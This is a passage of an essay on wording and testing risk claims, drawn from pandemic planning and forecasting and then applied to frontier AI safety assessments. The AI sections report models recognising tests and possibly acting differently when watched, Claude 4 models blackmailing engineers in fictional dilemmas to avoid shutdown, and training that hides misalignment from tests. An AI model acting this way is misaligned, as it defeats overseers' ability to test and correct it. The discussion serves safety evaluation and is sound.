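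Combining several pessimistic assumptions can also make a scenario much less likely than it looks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that at least half the population falls ill, and a 10% chance that at least 2.5% of the sick die. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. If the same features of a virus cause both, the chance could be as high as 10%. Readers need to know which the planners assumed.

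People often mistake the worst case for a forecast, as British newspapers did in the 2009 pandemic, and then accuse the planners of exaggerating. They can also mistake it for an upper limit. Planners, in turn, may prepare for the chosen scenario and neglect others that are just as plausible. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry found this fault in the plans from before 2020.

Using several scenarios reduces that danger. The Center for Outbreak Response Innovation (CORI) at Johns Hopkins University describes several ways H5N1 might develop. For each scenario, it rates the risk to people who work with animals, their close contacts, healthcare workers and the general public (*Avian Influenza A(H5)*, 2026). These ratings are conditional, so they commit CORI to a claim about what would follow if a scenario occurred, not about whether it will occur.

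CORI also says which scenario it thinks the country is in, and outsiders can check that. CORI's *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026) placed the United States in Scenario 2 on May 28. In that scenario, the virus spreads mostly among animals and there are no new human infections. By November that description was no longer accurate, because farm workers had caught the virus.

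### Words with numbers attached

British science advisers have borrowed a probability yardstick from the country's intelligence analysts. It gives each phrase a fixed range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
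| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The gaps are deliberate. They discourage analysts from arguing over whether a chance is 19% or 21%, which they could rarely settle.

The yardstick helps only if readers know about it. In January 2021 the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses wrote that there was a "realistic possibility" that a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, later called Alpha, was deadlier than earlier ones. On the yardstick, that phrase means slightly less than even odds, but in ordinary English it might suggest a chance of 10% or 20%. Three weeks later, with more data, the group changed the phrase to "likely", which put the chance above 50%. Printing the range beside the phrase would have made both statements clearer.

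The advisers also state their confidence, but they have been less consistent about it. In December 2020 the same group said it had "moderate confidence" that Alpha spread substantially more easily than other variants. Three days later it said it had "high confidence". The group could have meant that better evidence had arrived, that the claim had become more probable, or both. An adviser who says "highly likely, with low confidence" separates the probability from the strength of the evidence. The adviser puts the probability at 80% to 90% for now, but expects that new evidence could change it a lot.

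The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also stated its confidence without giving a probability when it assessed the American cattle outbreak in May 2024. On its scale, a higher level means that a virus poses a greater threat to people. UKHSA's *Influenza A(H5N1) 2.3.4.4b B3.13* (2024) placed the outbreak at level 3 with high confidence, and added that it "may have risen to level 4 (low confidence)". It was useful to disclose that the threat might be greater, but "may" isn't on the yardstick, so it could mean a 5% chance or a 45% one.

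Anyone can use the yardstick to check an adviser's calibration if the adviser writes down each claim in advance, with a date and a clear outcome.

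## How did the plans and forecasts fare when a pandemic came?

In early 1976, American health officials began preparing for an influenza pandemic without writing down how likely they thought it was. Several soldiers had fallen ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who later studied the episode, told WNYC Studios that the soldier's virus was of the same type as the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. By autumn the government was trying to vaccinate almost the entire population, but the virus never spread beyond the base.

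### Odds that nobody stated

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the government, reconstructed the decision. The advisers had argued from a handful of earlier cases. Flu viruses had changed sharply in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and some experts inferred an eleven-year cycle from the two gaps between those years. They also feared a repeat of 1918 because the swine flu virus was related to the 1918 virus, although nobody knew what had made the earlier virus so deadly.

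The advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible, but their recommendation gave no probability. Within days the health secretary told the White House budget director that a major epidemic would come in the autumn and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. It would have been harder to present the epidemic as certain if the recommendation had included even a rough probability.

Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended vaccinations in December. They did so because doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 recipients.

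Something with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen, so the missing pandemic doesn't prove that the advisers misjudged the risk. Neustadt and Fineberg make the better criticism that officials decided more than they had to. The government had to order the vaccine early because manufacturers needed months to produce it, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject people until the virus appeared somewhere else. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu might spread faster than clinics could hand out stockpiled vaccine. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stop vaccinating and store the vaccine instead, but never got a clear answer.

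In *Reflections*, the book's last chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg build on a recommendation by Congress's auditors that officials who must act on thin evidence should set dates for reconsidering their decisions. They add that officials should list their assumptions at the outset and say what evidence would change the decision.

A hypothetical calculation shows what this could have done in 1976. Suppose the advisers had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and had thought that a pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of showing itself somewhere by October. When October came without a single new outbreak, the chance would have fallen to about 2%:

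(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

Vaccination might still have been worthwhile at 2%, because a pandemic could have killed so many people. But the officials would have had to make that argument again with the new number.

### The wrong virus in 2009

By 2009 many governments had detailed pandemic plans, most shaped by H5N1 bird flu in Asia. The next pandemic virus came from pigs in North America. It was an H1N1 virus, a subtype that already circulated among people every winter, and many older people had some immunity to the new virus.

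Governments had to respond to the pandemic before they knew how dangerous it was. Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) wrote that May that early action is nearly certain to do some harm, such as rare vaccine reactions or the cost of closing schools. Officials must weigh this comparatively small harm against a much larger one that may never come.

This time the plans specified in advance what would change the response, but they used the wrong measure. The WHO raised its alert level according to how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Some European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so a mild virus could trigger purchases intended for a severe one. In July, British planners set a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. They cut it to 1,000 by late October as evidence came in, and fewer than 500 people died.

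Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the overreaction on the WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans", according to Inside Story. They also accused the WHO of dropping a requirement that a pandemic virus be completely new and cause widespread severe disease. On their account, the 2009 virus met only the new definition. If they are right, a forecast needs a fixed definition as well as a date, because "no pandemic in 2009" would have been correct under the old definition and wrong under the new one.

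### Planning for influenza and meeting a coronavirus

British planners kept their focus on influenza after 2009. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1* (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The National (2024) reports her finding that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable". The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had already produced deadly outbreaks.

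The government included new infectious diseases other than flu in its risk assessments, but presented them as a minor threat. The 2017 public risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic and up to 100 from an emerging infection. Covid-19 killed an estimated 230,000 people in Britain, according to The National. Planners had allowed for far more deaths than that from influenza, but the toll was more than two thousand times their maximum for an emerging infection.

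The choice of virus mattered because the plan relied on assumptions about how the virus would behave. The 2011 influenza strategy, the only pandemic strategy the government had, assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the country. It therefore concentrated on treating the sick and managing the deaths. Planners had hardly examined whether mass testing, contact tracing or restrictions on movement could hold back a slower virus. The government abandoned the strategy soon after Covid-19 arrived. Several countries in Asia and the Pacific held the virus back for a year or more, so the assumption was wrong for Covid-19, though it may have been right for flu.

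Influenza was still a reasonable first priority, since it had caused all the major respiratory pandemics of the previous century. After a pandemic, people can easily call it "foreseeable" whether its chance had been 1% or 30%, and planners can foresee far more threats than they can prepare for. The criticism of the untested assumption is stronger because it doesn't depend on hindsight. Anyone could have asked in 2011 what would happen if the next virus spread more slowly than flu.

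NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, notes that the inquiry found preparedness inadequate even though planners had prepared for an influenza outbreak. Hallett wants a new strategy, tested by a nationwide exercise at least every three years. That would provide more feedback than the old plan received, although an exercise only tests people against a scenario its designers thought of.

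### Did better-prepared countries lose fewer people?

The first edition of the Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, weeks before Covid-19 appeared, and so offered a rare chance to check a preparedness claim against events. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, on their health systems and international commitments, and on their "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

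Early comparisons reflected badly on the preparedness scores. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with reported Covid-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

Reported deaths are a poor measure, however, because a country that rarely tests for a disease will rarely report deaths from it. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts reported deaths worldwide at 5.94 million by the end of 2021, but estimates 18.2 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far deadlier for old people.

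Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They divided each country's estimated excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their ages. A country with 20,000 excess deaths and an expected 10,000 would get a ratio of 2. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index score and excess death rate was slightly positive, at 0.11. Afterwards it was −0.39, so higher scores went with fewer deaths. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

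The correction for under-reporting is the weak point. Ledesma and colleagues took their excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they used estimates from the WHO or The Economist instead, the relationship disappeared. In countries scoring below 40, the IHME figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Few of those countries have reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues prefer the IHME figures because those depend less on reported deaths, which is a fair argument. But if a model fills gaps using features that also raise a country's index score, such as better health care, it will partly create the correlation the researchers are looking for. Several of the researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped build the index.

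*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME data from 177 countries and found no meaningful relationship. It looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died, and adjusted for income, altitude, body weight and other factors as well as age. Choosing better death estimates therefore wouldn't settle the dispute, because researchers using the same source still disagree about what to adjust for.

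| Study | What it compared with the index | What higher-scoring countries had |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths per million, to July 2020 | More deaths |
| Bollyky and colleagues | Estimated infections, and deaths per infection, to September 2021 | No clear difference |
| Ledesma and colleagues, with IHME estimates | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Fewer deaths |
| Ledesma and colleagues, with WHO or Economist estimates | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | No clear difference |

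The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

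Counting studies can't resolve this. A 2025 review by Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, found twelve studies of mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no link. One study is counted twice because its result reversed over time. Studies that rely on the same reported deaths share the same bias, so seven of them may provide little more evidence than one.

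Recent work suggests that the index mostly measures wealth and good government. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoid most of the guesswork in counting deaths. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the overall correlation came from the gap between richer and poorer countries. It doesn't show that preparedness is useless, because any relationship is harder to detect in smaller groups.

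Age may also matter less among countries with good records. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) found that adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of a selected group of countries. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ledesma and colleagues, whose sample included many countries with much younger populations.

Among the parts of the index, government effectiveness was a better guide to a country's death ratio than emergency plans and drills were. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, its correlation with the death ratio was −0.60, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning, −0.12 for exercising the plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The last two were not distinguishable from zero. The United States had the highest overall score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower death ratios. Ledesma and colleagues say the index was an inventory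 of resources and plans, not a prediction, much as the CDC says of its virus scores. But governments that took a high rank as reassurance were using it as a prediction.

### Forecasts with the ranges written down

Forecasters who published ranges during the pandemic left a much clearer record. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople. They estimated how many people in the UK would be infected and how many would die by the end of the year, as well as the share of infected people who would die in the UK and the share worldwide. For each question, they gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 75% chance of containing the answer.

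The experts' middle estimate for British deaths was 30,000, but the official count reached 75,346. Only 36% of the experts gave a range that contained that count. On the other three questions, between 40% and 57% of them gave a range that contained the answer. Among laypeople, only 8% to 20% of ranges contained the answer, and even the most numerate quarter did worse than the experts on every question.

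Recchia and colleagues recruited people for the survey through social media and counted any statistician, modeller, epidemiologist, virologist or clinician as an expert, so the results may not apply to the government's own advisers. The four questions were also related, so a person who underestimated the epidemic could miss several at once. But specialists in the United States made the same mistake. In mid-March 2020, eighteen infectious disease modellers there together gave an 80% chance that the country would have between 10,500 and 81,500 reported cases on March 29, but it had 139,061. Their range for deaths by the end of the year did contain the outcome, partly because its upper limit was 1.2 million.

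From April 2020, the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected and scored weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Cramer, Ray and colleagues assessed 28 models over 79 weeks in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022). Most gave ranges that were too narrow. Three models' 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than half the time.

The Hub also combined all the eligible forecasts into one, called an ensemble. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time and its 50% ranges 53% of the time, and no single model came as close on both. It was seldom the best forecast for a given state and week, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Combining models helps when their errors differ, because one team's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

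| Forecast | Stated chance that the range holds the outcome | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| British experts, deaths in 2020 | 75% | 36% |
| British laypeople, deaths in 2020 | 75% | 10% |
| US ensemble, weekly deaths | 95% | 90% |
| US ensemble, weekly deaths | 50% | 53% |
| US "no change" model, weekly deaths | 95% | 88% |
| US "no change" model, weekly deaths | 50% | 51% |

The "no change" model assumed that deaths would stay at last week's level, and based its ranges on how much deaths had varied before. It was almost as well calibrated as the ensemble, but the ensemble's forecasts had 39% less error because its ranges were narrower or closer to the truth. The two rain forecasters illustrated this difference between calibration and usefulness.

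Error was about 76% higher for forecasts four weeks ahead than for forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead in every state, error at twenty weeks was roughly three to four times the one-week level. Calibration hardly changed between one week and four for most models. The teams widened their 95% ranges as they looked further ahead, so about the same share of outcomes fell inside them. Beyond four weeks that share held steady or fell, and the forecasters' biggest failing was not allowing enough for a new rise in deaths.

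Forecasts that were good on average also failed at the worst moments. The models tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Most of them shared this error, so combining them couldn't correct it. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

Forecasts of cases were even less reliable. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so forecasters can partly predict them from reported cases, but they have less warning of new cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined 9.7 million case forecasts. During the growth phases of three large waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges, and four-week forecasts did worse than one-week forecasts. The CDC stopped publishing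 case forecasts in December 2021 because of these failures. It could act on them only because the forecasters had written down ranges that could be checked against outcomes.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reviews two comparisons from Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, in which groups of people forecast Covid-19 cases better than models did, but combined models forecast deaths better. People may notice a coming holiday or a change in the rules before it shows in the data, whereas forecasting deaths depends more on calculation.

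All of these forecasts looked weeks or months ahead, and most came after the pandemic had begun, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone can judge the chance of a pandemic in the next five years. Kahneman and Klein's warning about uneven skill applies here. A team that is rightly confident in its forecasts of next week's deaths may carry that confidence over to a question on which nobody's forecasts have ever been scored.

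### Wrong forecasts and unused ones

Before 2020, Britain underestimated the threat of an emerging infection, allowing for only 100 deaths, and also failed to act on a warning. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS in an exercise called Alice, which pointed to the need for better ways to trace and quarantine people who had been exposed. When Covid-19 arrived, the country had no system that could do this on a large scale. The two failures need different remedies, because a better forecast would not have helped officials who already had the warning. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, lists the failure to learn from past exercises among the inquiry's main findings.

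In 1976 the problem was the opposite. Officials acted quickly and on a huge scale, but nobody had stated the risk clearly enough for the estimate to be revised.

A forecast is harder to test once it has changed what people do. On March 16, 2020, modellers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything about the virus. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, and far fewer people died. The estimate described what would happen without any response, so the death toll after the lockdown can't be used to test it, although some critics called it a failed prediction.

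The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, concluded that the government had done too little, too late. It cited modelling that suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Nobody can test that figure either, because the earlier lockdown didn't happen. The minutes and messages that show what advisers told ministers, and when, are firmer evidence for the charge of delay.

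## Which of these practices would suit claims about frontier systems?

Building codes can require a larger margin when evidence is weak because engineers can measure how much shaking a model of a building withstands. US federal judges can publish dissents because they keep their jobs whatever they write. Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions these practices depend on.

Practices for wording claims transfer most easily, because a developer can adopt them alone. Practices for drawing conclusions from tests or earlier cases need more adaptation, because models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and each new model may differ from the last in ways nobody has identified.

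| Practice | What it needs | Does frontier AI supply it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard of proof | Shared wording that someone enforces | Developers choose their own wording | Transfers, but works better if outsiders set the standard |
| Narrow claims | A decision no wider than the claim | No, because a general release covers countless uses | Needs changing |
| Risk and confidence stated apart | Separate grounds for judging the evidence | Yes | Transfers |
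| Precedent with distinguishing | Knowledge of which differences matter | For some known failures | Needs changing |
| Margins that grow when evidence is weak | A measure of what a safeguard can withstand | No | The formula fails, but the principle transfers |
| Published dissent | Dissenters with full access and secure jobs | Rarely | Needs changing |
| Several independent looks | Reviewers who don't share blind spots | Partly | Needs changing |
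| Reopening a claim after an event | Someone who notices the event and must respond | Partly | Transfers, if developers set the triggers in advance |

### The case for borrowing, and the case against

The best reason to borrow from older industries is that they have already learned from fatal accidents where safety arguments go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern civil aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that overlooked a danger, such as the single faulty sensor in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If AI is similar, developers will learn more from looking for dangers they have left out than from perfecting the tests they already have.

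Feakins and colleagues recommend keeping a hazard log, a running list of dangers that an organisation must deal with. The log takes few resources, and they think developers are well placed to keep one because they already publish test results and system cards. But they concede that many of safety engineering's numerical methods may not work for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit a difference that weighs against borrowing these practices. Engineers who assess an autopilot know which aircraft will carry it and that trained pilots will operate it, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, and nobody understands in detail how a trained model works.

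Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives a further reason for doubt, though he isn't discussing courts or building codes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, a long run of well-behaved models could come before a dangerous one, and people who relied on earlier cases would be most confident just before the failure.

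These objections are serious, but they matter most for precedents, margins and other practices that rely on test results. A developer who can't predict how its next model will behave can still say exactly what it is claiming and how good the evidence is.

### Models that recognise tests

Steel behaves the same whether or not engineers are testing it, but AI models can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where each record came from and combined the answers into a score.

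The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would score a random test record higher than a random real one about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found test recognition in 37 open models, so the problem isn't limited to a few companies.

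Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The study also did not measure whether recognising a test changes what a model does.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. But Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks had little effect on behaviour, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition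 Drift in Language Models* (2026). A high recognition score therefore doesn't prove that a model's test results are misleading.

Suppose a model passes all 300 of its safety tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 1%. But if it recognised 90% of the tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use, only the other 30 provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 10%.

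The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no consequences. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model recognises tests and whether it then behaves better or worse.

Anthropic has begun to publish the first figure. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. The complaint is fair, because without that information readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's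 results up or down.

### Standards of proof and narrow claims

Legal standards work because many courts use the same phrases and higher courts correct the courts that misuse them. The graded phrases in Anthropic's August risk report at least rank its claims, but nobody outside the company decides how much evidence each phrase requires.

Engineers have something closer to a legal standard of proof. Under an industry standard, a safety function may have to reach a stated safety integrity level, which sets how far it must reduce the risk. Feakins and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies' safety levels, but the companies defined those levels themselves. A developer could publish a useful standard of proof now, but one written by a regulator or industry body would be more useful because the developer couldn't relax it before a release.

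Reviewers of AI safety claims should be careful about deferring to developers the way appellate courts defer to trial judges. A trial judge saw the witnesses and has no stake in the outcome. A developer also knows more than its reviewers, but it has a large stake. If outside reviewers must rely on evidence the developer selected, they should say only that the conclusion is plausible on that evidence.

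A narrow safety claim is harder to apply to a new setting than it looks. Aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers but not software by itself, because the same program can be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another. An AI developer can likewise limit a claim to one model with certain safeguards and uses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) does this well. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in its tests of ethical dilemmas, and adds that this result describes the current tests and does not guarantee safety in all situations.

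A developer's decisions, however, are much broader than such claims. When the Supreme Court ruled narrowly for the Colorado baker, it left the wider question to later cases. A developer who releases a general-purpose model can't postpone questions about its other uses, because customers will start on them at once. Narrow claims would support the decision to release only if the developer also limited the release to the uses they cover, or disclosed which uses it had no evidence about.

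Courts sometimes assume a disputed point in favour of the side that will lose anyway. Developers can do the same with their hardest question by assuming that a model has undetected harmful aims, then asking whether their other protections would still prevent a disaster. Anthropic makes a claim of this kind in its August report but says only that such harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

That is a weak assurance, so the case still depends heavily on the separate claim that such aims are very unlikely. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4) based on these two claims alone. Anthropic gives no numbers for either phrase, so readers can't do this calculation with the company's own figures.

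### Risk and confidence

AI developers could rate the risk and the evidence separately, as pandemic planners do. When researchers learn that a model recognises more of its tests, its good results become weaker evidence of safety, but this doesn't show that the model is more dangerous. A developer with a single rating has to either ignore the finding or present it as a change in the risk.

Anthropic faced this choice after the test incidents. It moved to a "low" rating, but readers can't tell from that change whether the company thought harm had become more likely, trusted its evidence less, or both.

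Still, risk and confidence can't stay entirely separate when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a model's chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 10,000, but sees a 5% chance that its analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is about 1 in 1,700:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

If new doubts raise that 5% to 20%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 480, even though neither estimate has changed. The CDC can leave confidence out of its scores because it mainly uses them to rank viruses. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs the combined figure, and should show how it was calculated.

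### From one model to the next

An earlier model's behavior is good evidence about a new model only if people know what caused it and whether the same cause is present in the new model. After an earlier pattern had misled Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues looked for such causes, much as engineers did with building parts.

Up through Claude 4, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. But Claude 4 models could also use tools and act on their own, and in fictional dilemmas some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. In legal terms, Anthropic had not distinguished the new models from the old ones, although tool use was a relevant difference.

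The researchers then tried to fix the problem in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used three sets of fictional dilemmas to measure how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training text is given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
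| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows have nearly the same score, but one is better evidence than the other. Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Training on advice to people improved the audit results too, even though it used one twenty-eighth as much text and that text was much less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

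Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Anyone comparing two models' test scores should therefore first check whether either model has trained on cases like the test. If only one has, the scores aren't comparable, much as small welded joints in laboratories weren't comparable with large ones in buildings.

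Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests that the problem is common. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The improvement lasted through later training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for fixes to ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

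These findings can all be true. Chen and colleagues studied failures that researchers had already named and could measure, and checked whether each fix still worked in new settings. A new model may also fail in a way nobody has named. An earlier model is therefore reasonable evidence about known failures but much weaker evidence about unknown ones. Anthropic uses experience with earlier models to argue the harder claim that its current models are unlikely to have severe problems it doesn't know about. The same report lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

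The speed of releases makes all this harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) accompanied the release of Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. Even decades of experience with welded frames did not teach engineers enough about them.

At least two differences between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 make a clean result less informative for the newer model, though neither shows that it behaves worse. Mythos 5.2 recognised tests in a larger share of audits, and Lindsey reports that it is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found a similar change between two of its own models.

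The result of a comparison also depends on which earlier model is chosen. On its overall measure of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, so someone who wanted a favourable result could choose Mythos 5. If each model only has to be about as good as the last, small declines can add up without anyone noticing. Developers could avoid both problems by including the same older model in every comparison and requiring each new model to meet a fixed minimum.

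### Margins without a unit of strength

Anthropic already talks about safety margins. Because Claude Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, the company gave its safeguards "a wider safety margin", deliberately letting them block some harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its safeguards also sometimes caught harmless requests, though on average they acted in less than 5% of sessions.

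This margin differs from the kind engineers use, which compares two amounts of shaking. Nobody has agreed on a unit for how much attack an AI safeguard can withstand. A developer can count the harmless requests its filter blocks, but that count doesn't measure how much harder the filter is to break.

Hours of skilled effort may be a poor unit for measuring attacks, because attacks differ from earthquakes in two ways. Once someone publishes a way through a safeguard, others can use it with almost no effort, whereas a building doesn't get weaker when someone works out how another one collapsed. The threat from attackers also grows, while the reference earthquake for a site changes only when scientists revise their estimates. If attackers became twice as capable every six months, a safeguard that could withstand twice the expected attack would have no margin left after six months.

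The FEMA formula therefore can't be applied to frontier systems, because it needs a measured strength. But developers could still follow the rule behind it, that weak evidence must have consequences for the developer. A developer could decide before testing that a "fair" rating for its evidence would mean fewer users or closer monitoring, and that a "poor" rating would mean no general release.

Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones and its targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt the test, but a rule like the engineers' would have required extra protection because of that doubt,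 until someone ran a better test.

### Dissent and independent looks

A dissenting judge has seen the same record as the majority and doesn't need its permission to publish. Employees who disagree with a company's risk rating have usually seen the evidence behind it, but they work for the company. Outside reviewers are more independent, but they see less of the evidence, and Anthropic could veto publication of at least one of their reviews.

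*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing a document by Anthropic, reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. This refusal may be the nearest thing to a dissent so far, and readers learned more from it than they would have from another "very low" rating. Developers could make this normal by promising in advance to publish every reviewer's conclusion, including "we cannot tell". Garrett's data suggest that dissents are a poor guide to which rulings are wrong, so the benefit would come from the objections, which people could check after the next incident.

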